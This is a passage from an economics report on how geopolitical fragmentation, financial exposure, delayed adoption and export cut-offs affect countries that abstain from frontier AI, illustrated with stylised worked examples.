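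A division in AI would probably also be uneven. García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, argues that governments can restrict hardware supply chains but that software still crosses borders too easily for a complete separation. Russian companies, for example, have built national models on Chinese weights. A country caught between the blocs is therefore more likely to run short of chips than of models.

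### How fragmentation slows the spread of AI

*AI in a Fragmenting World* (Eichengreen, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) is the most direct study of the subject. It examines how fragmentation affects the speed at which AI spreads between countries, the size of the gains and who gets them, with particular attention to the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan. It starts from the fact that a few economies do nearly all the frontier innovation, so every other country has to benefit either by supplying part of the chain or by adopting AI. How much a country gains depends on its place in trade networks and its preparedness. A country that refuses to adopt AI can benefit only as a supplier.

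In their analysis, fragmentation slows the spread of AI in four ways. It raises trade costs, as the server tariff does in the Carnegie model. It restricts flows of technology and data. In a simulation by Cerutti and colleagues, halving access for most emerging and low-income countries reduced their GDP by about 1% on average. It splits digital services, so that a company may need one cloud provider for its Chinese customers and another for its American ones. It also reduces cross-border investment and collaboration. *Connector Economies in a Fragmenting World* (2025) estimates that direct investment between geopolitically distant blocs fell by 30% after early 2022, relative to investment within blocs.

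Countries cannot trade AI services if data cannot cross their borders. In *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), the OECD and the WTO modelled several ways of governing data flows. Restrictions make trade more expensive, but some regulation increases trust in foreign sellers. If every country fully restricted its data flows, world GDP would fall by about 4.5%. Splitting data rules along geopolitical lines would lower it by about 1%. Removing all the rules would also lower it by nearly 1%, because trust would fall, whereas open flows with common safeguards would raise it by about 1.8%.

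A government can therefore keep its residents' data away from foreign AI at a moderate cost if its rules still let data move to places with similar safeguards. The cost rises if its partners respond by keeping their own data at home. A back office that processes European insurance claims, for example, can't work without European customers' files. These estimates overlap with the IMF's and the Forum's, so adding the percentages would count some losses twice.

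### How a connector could come out ahead

Eichengreen and colleagues conclude that connectors, countries that keep trade and technology links with several blocs, could capture the flows that rivals divert from each other and "outperform even the no-fragmentation benchmark". If American firms stop buying servers from China, somebody else has to assemble them, and a country on good terms with both sides can buy Chinese parts and sell the finished servers to American customers.

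Whether this leaves the connector better off depends on how much business it captures, how much of the value it keeps, and what fragmentation costs it in other ways:

change in income = (diverted trade ÷ number of connectors) × share kept as income − general loss from fragmentation

Suppose the blocs divert trade worth 60 through connectors of equal size, each with an income of 100. Fragmentation costs every connector 2, through dearer chips and slower adoption of AI. A country that does real manufacturing keeps 20% of the value passing through it, while one that mostly relabels goods keeps 5%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

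| Number of connectors | Change in income, keeping 20% | Change in income, keeping 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | +1 |
| 3 | +2 | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 10 | −0.8 | −1.7 |

*Demystifying Trade Patterns In A Fragmenting World* (Schulze and Xin, 2025) distinguishes countries that increase their own production to replace Chinese exports to the United States from countries that Chinese goods only pass through. Both kinds sell more to America, so rising exports alone do not show that a country is gaining much. Rerouting is also easier for Washington to stop than new production, with a tariff based on where the parts come from.

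The first column shows why many countries cannot all be connectors on the same terms. Each newcomer takes a share of the same diverted trade, and competition would also drive down the 20%, which the table holds fixed. But connectors can do different jobs, with Vietnam assembling electronics, Singapore handling data and the Gulf selling computing time. More connectors also make the blocs less separate, which reduces the general loss. Nearly everyone would be better off with many connectors than with none, but as their number grew, fewer of them would be better off than if fragmentation had never happened.

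A country also needs permission from both powers to act as a connector. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments, align with one side on some issues only and mediate between rival sets of rules. Tran also warns that staying non-aligned has become increasingly difficult because countries depend so heavily on both powers for trade, technology and finance. If either power required countries to drop the other in order to get its chips, a connector's links would become a liability.

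So far, the evidence that connectors lose less is stronger than the evidence that they gain. *Connector Economies in a Fragmenting World* finds that investment in connectors kept up with investment within blocs but did not overtake it. The countries that benefited most had advantages that declaring neutrality does not provide, such as manufacturing skills or indirect access to a major market. The World Economic Forum estimates that current policies reduce growth by 0.1 percentage points in Indonesia, a neutral country, and by 0.4 to 0.6 points in the United States, a bloc leader, according to The Tribune.

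Eichengreen and colleagues say that diversified links can cushion the damage for the Middle East and its neighbours, but that a net gain requires lower trade costs for AI-related goods and services, better preparedness and local AI capacity. The IMF forecasts that AI adoption would add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to growth in the Middle East and Central Asia, depending partly on digital readiness. A country that banned the use of AI could still assemble servers for both blocs, but it would find it much harder to trade in AI services, and its firms would have little chance to build the local capacity on which the larger gains depend.

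## How AI profits and losses abroad reach a country through finance

A country that opts out of frontier AI, by neither building nor using it, can still own shares in the companies that make it, even if it supplies them with nothing. Its pension funds probably own some already, because a fund that tracks a world share index buys large listed companies in proportion to their market value. These shares bring the country some of the profits from AI and expose it to losses in a crash. AI abroad can also affect the interest its government pays, the value of its currency and the taxes it can collect.

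### What a fund gains and loses on AI shares

Suppose a country's pension and sovereign funds are worth 50% of GDP, and 20% of their money is in AI-related shares. If those shares fall by 40%, the country loses 4% of a year's GDP:

50% × 20% × 40% = 4%

A country that owns foreign AI-related shares gains when they rise and loses when they fall, and the amounts are larger when its fund is larger. Norway's sovereign fund invests only abroad and is worth more than three times the country's GDP. If a fifth of the fund were in AI-related shares, a 40% fall in those shares would cost at least 24% of GDP, and a 40% rise would gain as much. Many poor countries own hardly any foreign shares, so they would miss both the gain and the loss.

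The 4% gain comes once, but a country that abstains loses income every year. In the earlier example based on the IMF's high scenario, a country like Italy lost about a fifth of one year's income over its first ten years without AI, not counting the investment that higher productivity would have attracted. The table splits that loss, assuming wages are 60% of income and the government collects 40% of all income in tax.

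| Gain or loss over ten years | Share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|
| Gain on AI shares after a 40% rise | 4% |
| Tax revenue forgone | 8% |
| Wages forgone, before tax | 12% |
| All income forgone | 20% |

The tax and wage figures overlap because some of the tax would have come from those wages. The shares would have to triple in value to cover the whole loss. In the IMF's low scenario, the loss is about 7% of a year's GDP, and a 40% rise covers more than half of it. But the loss of income continues after the tenth year. If the government spends 3% of the fund's gain each year so that the money lasts, it can cover only 0.12% of GDP a year. The continuing loss in the high scenario is about 4.4% a year, going by the IMF's result for the EU and Switzerland, which includes the effect of that investment.

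Residents would forgo somewhat less than the full 4.4% of GDP that adopting AI would add, because part of that gain would go to foreign owners of capital, whom Cerutti and colleagues leave out of their IMF model. If owners of capital receive 40% of the gain and foreigners own a quarter of that capital, about 0.4% of GDP would go abroad and residents would gain about 4%.

A country can own shares in AI companies whether or not it uses AI, so the gain on them doesn't make abstaining any cheaper. The shares are more useful to an abstaining country as insurance. If AI is very productive and profitable, the country forgoes a lot of income at home but earns more from its shares. If AI disappoints, the shares lose money, but the country has given up little by not using AI.

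This insurance fails if AI is very useful but earns its makers little. Users abroad would then get most of the benefit, and the abstaining country would lose money on its shares as well as missing the productivity gains. According to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026), the European Central Bank (ECB) thinks competition from cheaper models could undermine the earnings investors expect. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, likewise finds it very uncertain how much of the market will go to "good enough" AI that many firms can supply. A fund can reduce this risk by also owning companies that use AI, such as foreign banks and retailers.

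A government can also have its fund invest in AI at home. Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund backs a $100 billion programme to build a national AI industry, according to CFR's *AI's Economic Winners*. Investing this way is a form of taking part in AI. It also ties the fund's returns to the success of the domestic economy, whereas foreign shares would help insure the country if that economy did badly.

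### How a crash would spread

A country could lose money in an AI crash even if its funds sold all their AI shares, because AI companies now borrow heavily. The largest American technology companies used to pay for investment out of their own earnings, but their plans have become too expensive for that, according to *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Private credit funds, which are non-bank funds that lend directly to companies, had lent over $200 billion to AI-related firms by January 2026. The BIS economists estimate that this could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030.

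They also point out that lenders and shareholders seem to disagree about AI companies. These companies pay private credit funds about 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, almost the same as other borrowers, so lenders apparently regard them as ordinary risks. Shareholders, judging by share prices, expect extraordinary profits. Either the lenders are underestimating the danger or the shareholders are expecting too much.

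Some of the debt is hard to see. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes "shadow borrowing", in which a separate company borrows to build data centres so that the debt mostly stays off the technology company's accounts. Insurers and private credit funds supply much of the money, and banks provide credit lines. A foreign pensioner could therefore be exposed to an American data centre through an insurance company that owns no technology shares.

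AI companies also finance one another. For example, a chipmaker might invest in an AI developer that promises to buy its chips. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer. In the IMF article *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) report on 14 such deals since 2023. Investors provided about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue.

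Vamvakidis and Wu also worry that many pension funds and insurers could try to sell at once, because these institutions increasingly own assets that are hard to sell quickly, and they rely on the same asset managers. The price of assets unrelated to AI would then fall too.

Euro area investors are directly exposed through bonds that AI companies have issued in euros, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). Banks have little direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets but could suffer through their close links with other financial firms, according to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). The review also describes banks as well placed to absorb shocks.

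Emerging economies could lose foreign capital even if they own no AI assets. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2026) finds that foreign investment funds and other non-bank investors in these economies are more sensitive to global risk than local investors. If a US market crash made them sell Kenyan bonds, Kenya's borrowing costs would rise whatever its policy on AI. Vamvakidis and Wu add that recent shocks have already left many emerging economies with smaller financial buffers.

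Aldasoro and colleagues, economists at the BIS, call the overall risks "moderate". By mid-2025, American spending on data centres and chip factories had reached about 1% of GDP, half the size of the rise in technology investment during the dot-com boom of the 1990s. When earlier investment booms ended, annual growth in the countries that had them slowed by more than 1 percentage point on average. The slowdown was largest after the dot-com boom, even though that boom was small relative to GDP. The BIS economists think the damage could spread further this time, because investors have bought so many American shares to gain exposure to AI and because some of the borrowing is hidden.

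Their assessment may already be too mild, because borrowing has grown since January. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the AI boom is offsetting some of the damage from high oil and gas prices. If the boom ended suddenly, countries that import energy would lose that support while still paying for expensive oil. The IMF's forecasts assume only that growth in AI demand will moderate.

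### Capital and interest rates

Even without a crash, AI can affect an abstaining country's finances by attracting money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. *ECB varnar* (Colliander, 2026) reports a warning from the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, that AI companies now compete with governments for capital. A government with no interest in AI may have to offer higher yields to sell its bonds.

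Expectations alone could have the same effect. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save now, while companies want to borrow more to invest. Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, then rise before AI has raised anybody's income. Barhoumi and colleagues point out in their IMF note that this is a particular problem for governments with large debts. The standard formula for public debt shows why it would be worse for one that abstains:

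change in debt ratio ≈ (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio − primary surplus

Suppose two countries each have debts of 100% of GDP, and AI raises interest rates everywhere by 1 percentage point. One country uses AI and grows by an extra 0.4 points a year, roughly the EU's gain in the IMF's high scenario. Once it has refinanced its old bonds, its ratio of debt to GDP rises by an extra 0.6 points a year. The country that abstains from AI pays the higher interest rate without the extra growth, so its ratio rises by an extra 1 point a year. After ten years, its debt is about 4% of GDP higher than the other country's, entirely because it grew more slowly.

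A country that lends more abroad than it borrows would benefit from higher rates. Its existing bonds would lose value at first, but it would earn more whenever it reinvested.

AI shows little sign so far of driving interest rates. Barhoumi and colleagues found limited evidence that markets expected extremely rapid growth soon. Long-term government borrowing costs have since reached their highest level in two decades, according to Xinhua, but Vamvakidis and Wu attribute the rise mainly to inflation, worries about public debt and, in some countries, stronger growth.

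Barhoumi and colleagues also describe how investment could move from countries less prepared for AI to those with clear regulation, reliable energy and good access to data. This comes from a workshop where about 50 economists, AI experts and IMF staff discussed scenarios, so there is no estimate of how much money would move. A ban on AI would discourage some investors even if the country had cheap power and skilled workers, although it might not deter a mining company.

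### Why rich adopters' currencies could weaken

Economists usually expect a country's currency to strengthen when its industries become more productive. This is the Balassa–Samuelson effect, and it depends on the difference between traded goods and local services. Suppose factory productivity rises by 10% while barbers work at the same speed as before. World markets set the price of the factories' products, so the factories can afford to pay workers 10% more. Barbers' wages have to rise as much, or barbers would leave for the factories, so haircuts cost 10% more. If local services make up 60% of spending, the country's overall prices rise by 6% relative to those abroad, which economists call a real appreciation.

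Cerutti and colleagues find that AI could cause a real depreciation in rich countries, because it raises productivity in local services such as education and health care more than in most traded industries. Suppose AI makes clinics 10% more productive and factories only 4%. Wages rise by 4% everywhere, and a clinic visit becomes about 5.5% cheaper. Overall prices fall by about 3%, which is a real depreciation. In the full model, more productive services also help push up wages, which factories have to match, so the currency weakens further to keep exporters competitive.

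The IMF economists expect rich countries' currencies, especially the dollar, to depreciate modestly in real terms, mostly against those of emerging and low-income economies. This would slightly improve the current accounts of the United States and other rich countries, because the extra exports would outweigh the foreign borrowing and imports that come with higher investment.

None of the regions in the model abstains, but the same reasoning suggests that an abstaining country's currency would strengthen in real terms against those of rich adopters. Its residents could take cheaper holidays in America, while its exporters would find it harder to compete there. Its AI shares could also be worth less at home. If American AI shares rose by 40% in dollars and the dollar fell by 5% on currency markets, the gain in local money would be 33%. The fund in the earlier example would then gain 3.3% of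 GDP instead of 4%. (If the real depreciation came entirely from lower American prices, the exchange rate would not change and the fund would lose nothing in conversion.)

The result depends on hospitals and schools using AI. The model assumes that they benefit in proportion to how many of their jobs are exposed to it, but they may adopt it more slowly than software companies and banks, which sell abroad. If most of the gains went to those traded services, the dollar could strengthen, as the usual theory predicts. Foreign demand for American AI shares could also push the dollar up for years, since investors need dollars to buy them. A model without foreign ownership cannot capture that effect.

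### Whether there is anyone to tax

Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, counts 193 countries with no frontier developer "to tax and regulate". All of them face losing jobs to AI without being able to tax the firms that profit. The American government can tax the developers and use the money to support displaced workers. Participants at the IMF workshop shared this concern. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the loss of tax revenue would be most severe in countries that mainly consume AI services.

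Owning shares can replace some of that revenue. The United States taxes corporate profits at 21%, so of every $100 a developer earns, at most $79 is left for shareholders. A foreign government would have to own about 27% of the company to receive as much as the US Treasury does. But a small country needs far less to match American revenue per person. Norway, with about one-sixtieth of the American population, would need less than 0.5%. Its sovereign fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. If it held the same share of each AI company, Norway would receive more than three times as much per person from their profits as the US Treasury does.

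Leicht's argument is therefore weak for Norway and strong for a country with no savings abroad. Governments without a large fund can still tax their residents' income from foreign shares, but those shares mostly belong to richer people, who may be able to move their money.

A government can also tax the use of AI. The EU already requires foreign companies to charge value-added tax (VAT) on digital services they sell to European consumers, at the rate of the customer's country. Businesses can usually reclaim VAT on what they buy, so VAT would raise little directly from a bank that replaced its staff with AI. A tax on the developer's local sales would cover the bank's payments for AI, but it risks a dispute with the United States. Canada dropped a similar tax on digital companies in June 2025 after the United States broke off trade talks over it.

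The following example uses invented numbers to compare what governments lose and recover. AI eliminates wages worth 5% of GDP, which the government had taxed at 35%, and the workers find no other jobs.

| Who gets the 5% of GDP | Lost wage tax | New tax | Net change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic firms, which pay 20% tax on profits | 1.75% | 1.0% | −0.75% |
| A foreign developer, untaxed | 1.75% | 0 | −1.75% |
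| A foreign developer, with a 10% tax on its sales | 1.75% | 0.5% | −1.25% |
| Foreign rivals that take an abstaining country's export business | 1.75% | 0 | −1.75% |

In practice most of the workers would eventually find other jobs, and the developer might pass the sales tax on to its customers. But the table suggests that where the profits are matters more than whether a country has its own developer. If competition makes AI cheap, firms that use it can keep most of the savings, and their own government can tax them. A country that bans AI has no such firms and no AI sales to tax. It can still lose wages to AI abroad, and it can recover revenue only through the foreign shares that it or its residents own.

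## Whether a country that waits can catch up

A government that keeps frontier AI out today can let it in later, and adopting late costs a country much less than never adopting. The difference depends on how fast AI raises output elsewhere, how soon the country can get good models and how long its firms take to reorganise around them. Waiting can mean using no AI for some years, or refusing closed frontier models and running open-weight ones that are a few months behind.

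### What a delay costs

Suppose AI adds a fraction g to a country's output every year. A country that follows the same path T years later has a lower income by about:

income lost to a delay ≈ g × T

If AI adds 1% a year to income and a country adopts it one year late, the country's income stays about 1% lower each year than it could have been. If the country never adopts AI, its delay grows by a year every year, so the gap widens for as long as AI keeps adding to output elsewhere.

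| Delay | AI adds 1% a year | AI adds 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.25% | 2.4% |
| One year | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| Five years | 4.9% | 38% |
| Never adopts, after ten years | 9.5% | 61% |
| Never adopts, after twenty years | 18% | 85% |

The table accounts for compounding, so a five-year delay at 10% produces a loss of 38% rather than the 50% given by the short formula. The first column is close to the higher ten-year productivity estimates described earlier. The second corresponds to the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues.

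A country that starts late can also narrow the gap. Suppose AI adds 1% a year to income, and a country waits five years and then makes two years of progress in each calendar year. Its income gap peaks at about 5% and closes by the tenth year, at a total cost of about a quarter of one year's income. Over the same decade, staying five years behind would cost about three-eighths of a year's income, and never adopting would cost about half.

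The difference between adopting late and never adopting would be even larger if AI eventually stopped adding to growth, as it does in the task formula. If AI raised growth for only ten years after adoption, a country that adopted five years late would catch up in year fifteen, while one that never adopted would stay 9.5% behind.

### How far open models lag

The best evidence that a country loses little by waiting comes from open-weight models. Raschka measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score to the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day until it reached the 93 days mentioned earlier. Measuring the lag only on release day therefore makes open models look closer to closed ones than they are for most of the year.

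The launch lags show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. Epoch AI measures the lag on its own index of general capability. Its earlier average was three months, and its average for early 2026 was four. By the formula, a four-month delay costs about 0.3% of income if AI adds 1% a year, and about 3% if it adds 10%.

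The evidence from cybersecurity is less reassuring. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version and put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten. On narrow tasks, the model performed like a closed model from February 2026, but on simulated networks, which take many steps to break into, it performed like one from November 2025.

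The gap in what models can do can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months and that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. If the length doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long. Raschka adds that the laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the producing countries' lead is probably longer than it appears from public models.

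Catching up this way depends on developers continuing to publish model weights. Leicht considers that unreliable, because developers struggle to earn money from models they give away, and China might stop once other countries depend on its releases. Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. If the releases stopped, a country that relied on them would fall a year further behind every year, just like a country that never adopts AI.

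### Why falling prices are a weak reason to wait

The price of a given level of AI performance is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess has fallen about 13-fold a year. That is four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as the cost of lithium batteries. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did so for 0.04 cents a question.

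At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and about $6 in two. The falling price is a reason to wait only if AI is not yet worth its current price. Users mostly pay for AI as they use it, so a tax office that starts now would pay the same lower price next year as one that waits. Waiting saves the office only this year's bill, and it loses whatever the AI would have done for it this year.

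Waiting makes more sense for one-off purchases, such as a data centre or a national model, because they lose value quickly as better ones appear. The 13-fold fall applies to a fixed score, so a buyer who always wants the newest model may not pay less each year.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that closed models are also becoming cheaper at any given level of performance. A country that wants a cheap, adequate model may be able to buy one from an American company rather than rely on an open one.

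### When a lead grows by itself

The delay formula assumes that the latecomer follows the leader at a fixed distance. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, examines when the distance would grow without anyone intending it. The model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and AI that can do any work people do. It tracks the gaps between the blocs in the quality of their AI, in its deployment (how much work it does), in AI hardware and in other capital:

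income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (quality gap + deployment gap)

The gaps are logarithms of ratios, so adding them is the same as multiplying the ratios.

The follower closes each gap by copying, licensing and investing. But the gaps also feed each other. Better AI is easier to deploy, and wider deployment produces data and experience that improve the AI. If chips are plentiful and AI does not speed up its own improvement, the lead fades when:

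catch-up rate in quality × catch-up rate in deployment > effect of deployment on quality × effect of quality on deployment

Suppose each gap would shrink by 14% a year on its own, halving in about five years, but also adds 10% of its size to the other gap every year. If the two gaps are equal, both shrink by 4% a year and the follower slowly catches up. If each adds 20% instead, both grow by 6% a year and the follower never catches up, even though it copies the leader as fast as before.

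The lead can become permanent in two other ways. The first is an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the work of improving AI, so the quality gap keeps widening. The second is a shortage of chips. At first, the shortage limits how widely the leader can deploy its AI. But if the leader spends its extra income on more chips, the follower cannot afford to keep up, and the shortage helps preserve the lead. Slow investment in other capital mostly delays these outcomes rather than preventing them.

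Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges and a head start of three months to two years. The shares below vary with the length of the head start and the speed of investment.

| Outcome over twenty years | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The lead fades | 20–24% |
| The lead grows, but stays below 100-fold | 16–38% |
| The leader's income becomes at least 100 times the follower's | 39–62% |

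A longer head start made the gaps more extreme but hardly changed how often the lead faded. In the middle group, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after twenty years.

The bottom row depends heavily on one input, and five-eighths of the range for that input assumes an intelligence explosion. Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% included one. In the roughly 1,500 runs without an explosion, the lead faded more than half the time, and only 82 runs, about one in eighteen, reached a 100-fold gap. The simulations are therefore better evidence about what makes a lead permanent than about how likely a permanent lead is.

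The follower in the model is also a rival bloc trying to catch up, which doesn't describe an abstaining country. A ban would lower the country's catch-up rates, so a lead that would otherwise have faded could grow.

The model, however, keeps the catch-up rates constant no matter how large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if catching up got faster as the gap widened, the gap would grow very large but not without limit. And a follower with an income 100 times smaller than the leader's could still be richer than it is today.

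Sytsma also tested two policies that a follower could adopt once the leader is five times richer. The stronger one restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and deployment. At medium strength, it prevented a 100-fold gap in about two-thirds of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6% of those with one. Acting earlier generally worked better. But a small country cannot restrict American chip supplies, and Sytsma did not test a follower that simply starts using AI late.

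### What abstaining costs in Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and colleagues, at the Carnegie Endowment, describe four scenarios, which combine slow or fast progress with a small or large frontier premium. They don't estimate what abstaining would cost in each, so the table compares the scenarios using invented numbers: AI adds 1% a year to output when progress is slow and 10% when it is fast, and cheap alternatives are three months behind when the premium is small and two years behind when it is large.

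| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Cost of refusing only the frontier | Cost of using no AI, after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | 0.25% | 4.9% |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | 2.4% | 38% |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | 17% | 38% |

Under Adopt for Advantage, a government can refuse the best models at almost no cost, and even a total ban does damage slowly enough for a later government to reverse it. Under Tiered Access, refusing them costs about eight times as much, or 2% of income, which a country might still accept for other reasons.

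A total ban and a partial one differ most in Transform or Die. Nearly everyone there can get strong AI cheaply, so a country that runs open models loses little, while one that uses no models has competitors everywhere that do. Open models have recently lagged the frontier by three or four months, which suggests that the advantage of frontier models is fairly small at present, at least for models on public sale.

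In the Chokepoint World scenario that Winter-Levy and colleagues describe, a few firms build systems that others cannot easily copy. The firms find ways to stop distillation (training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers). American export controls keep the best chips scarce. The gap between American and Chinese systems then grows, and security agencies push to restrict who may use the strongest models.

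A country with nothing to bargain with might not be offered frontier AI. Refusing it would then cost nothing extra, because the country would have been two years behind anyway. But if the country used no AI at all, its income after five years would be 25% lower than that of a country using the second-best systems.

The Carnegie researchers warn that the two variables are related and that the world may move from one scenario to another. Progress that depends on huge amounts of compute could be fast and also favour whoever owns the most. The delay formula also connects the variables, because at a fixed lag, faster progress makes the best systems more useful relative to the alternatives. A government that planned for Adopt for Advantage could therefore find that its policy has much greater drawbacks within a few years, even if open models have fallen no further behind.

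### Whether a country needs the best model

Leicht argues that small differences between models could matter a great deal because AI will make competition faster and more international. High-frequency traders already pay for enormous infrastructure to trade microseconds faster, and he expects similar pressure to spread to whole industries. Governments would need strong models to handle large numbers of AI-written filings, lawsuits and complaints. Attackers will also use near-frontier systems that they have stolen, jailbroken or downloaded, so a country that defends itself with weaker AI accepts a security risk. He admits that not every future requires the best AI for every purpose, but he thinks the need for it is likely enough that a responsible government should not go without it.

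In an interview with Reed, Leicht makes the stronger claim that countries that own frontier AI will keep pulling further ahead. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* similarly warns that states that limit their use of frontier systems to avoid dependence could face widening economic and military gaps if breakthroughs happen elsewhere.

The counterargument is that most work doesn't need the best model. Mozilla's September figures put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla concludes that either an open or a closed model will do for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly.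 It also warns against measuring the gap with one fixed set of benchmarks, since every benchmark suits the models of its own period.

Price and control matter more to some users than a few points on an index. Munga (2026) writes in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that for African developers, choosing a model is a practical question of affordability, access and agency. A clinic may be better off paying for a thousand answers from a good model than for fifty from the best one.

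Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of work in mind. An adequate translation of a tax letter is no less useful because a rival has a better one. But in trading, cyber defence or a race to patent a drug, the second-best system can lose to the best one however good it is. If a tenth of a country's income came from such contests, and weaker AI lost it a fifth of that, refusing the frontier would cost 2% of income. Both numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the first. The share of income from such contests is probably higher in Britain or Singapore, which have large financial industries, than in a mainly agricultural country.

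Leicht himself recommends a mix of domestic systems below the frontier and imported frontier ones. A government could buy frontier access for its cyber defenders and most competitive exporters and let everyone else use cheaper models. The "good enough" argument is therefore a reasonable case for refusing frontier AI in most offices, but not for banning all AI.

### What a late adopter cannot download

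A late adopter can copy a model in hours, but it still needs chips to run it, and other countries are accumulating AI hardware. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that China's disadvantage against the United States comes mainly from having about a ninth as much AI compute, and less from being a few months behind in research. More compute lets a country run more AI workers at once. A latecomer with the same model but few chips would have to rent capacity abroad or ration use of the model, although falling costs per task would help.

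Firms also have to change how they work. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) argues that governments pay too little attention to the investments that have to accompany AI. Digital platforms, for instance, needed 3G networks and better data compression before they could change how people shop and work. The paper adds that Britain puts public money into compute and research without any commitment from institutions to adopt the results.

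This reorganisation probably takes longer than open models take to catch up, so for most of the economy, when firms start matters far more than which model they start with. Suppose a typical firm needs three years to rebuild its work around AI, and AI adds 1% a year to output. A country that starts today with the newest closed model is then three years behind what the technology allows and forgoes 2.9% of its income. If it starts today with a model three months older, it forgoes 3.2%. If it bans AI for five years and then buys the newest model, it is eight years behind and forgoes 7.7%.

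The knowledge firms gain in those three years is hard to buy. Staff find out which tasks AI gets wrong, and managers learn how to check its work and whom to hold responsible for mistakes. Firms also need to put their records in a form that the software can read. In Sytsma's model, deployment improves the AI, but it also improves the skills of the people who use it, and a country with a ban gets neither benefit. Some of its best programmers and scientists might also move abroad, where they could use AI.

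A country that adopts AI late can copy methods that worked elsewhere, hire people with experience and skip tools that others have abandoned. Many African countries similarly adopted mobile phones without first building full landline networks. But a farmer could use a phone the day he bought it, while an insurance company has to redesign its claims department to make good use of AI.

A country's existing industries, institutions and infrastructure also affect how hard it is to start late. Leicht and Ball (*The Race Worth Winning*, 2026) think that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Unlike the poorest countries, middle powers already have working industries and bureaucracies that can use it. The poorest countries lose less by waiting now, but they may need much longer to catch up once they begin, because they also have to build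 electricity supplies, schools and public records. A government that might later end a ban on AI could exempt universities and a few public agencies, so that some people would already know how to use AI when the ban ended.

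## What happens when a producing country withdraws access

A country that adopts frontier AI early keeps what it would lose by waiting, but if it buys closed models from abroad, the producing country's government can cut off its access. The United States did this for the first time in June 2026, and users everywhere lost access to two of Anthropic's models for 19 days. A country that never uses frontier AI gives up a steady gain to avoid such occasional losses, so whether abstaining leaves it better off depends on how often cut-offs happen and how long they last.

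### Power over a hub

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this kind of power weaponised interdependence. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can use it against countries that depend on the network. The state can watch the traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or deny access, which they call the chokepoint effect. SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks, has been used in both ways. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury searched SWIFT's records for terrorist finance, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European and American pressure.

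Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that AI fits the pattern, except that the hub is a handful of products and the clouds that serve them. When Anthropic disabled its models in June, customers who used them through other companies' clouds lost access at the same moment, because the order applied to the developer. So a foreign bank that buys one model through two clouds still has only one supplier.

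AI could also give a producing country a way to monitor foreign users, who type in contracts, source code and draft policies. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to help it detect attempts to get round the model's safeguards. It later promised to notify the US government of significant patterns of misuse. The stated purpose is security, but a foreign ministry would struggle to tell if American officials began using such data for something else.

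### Nineteen days in June 2026

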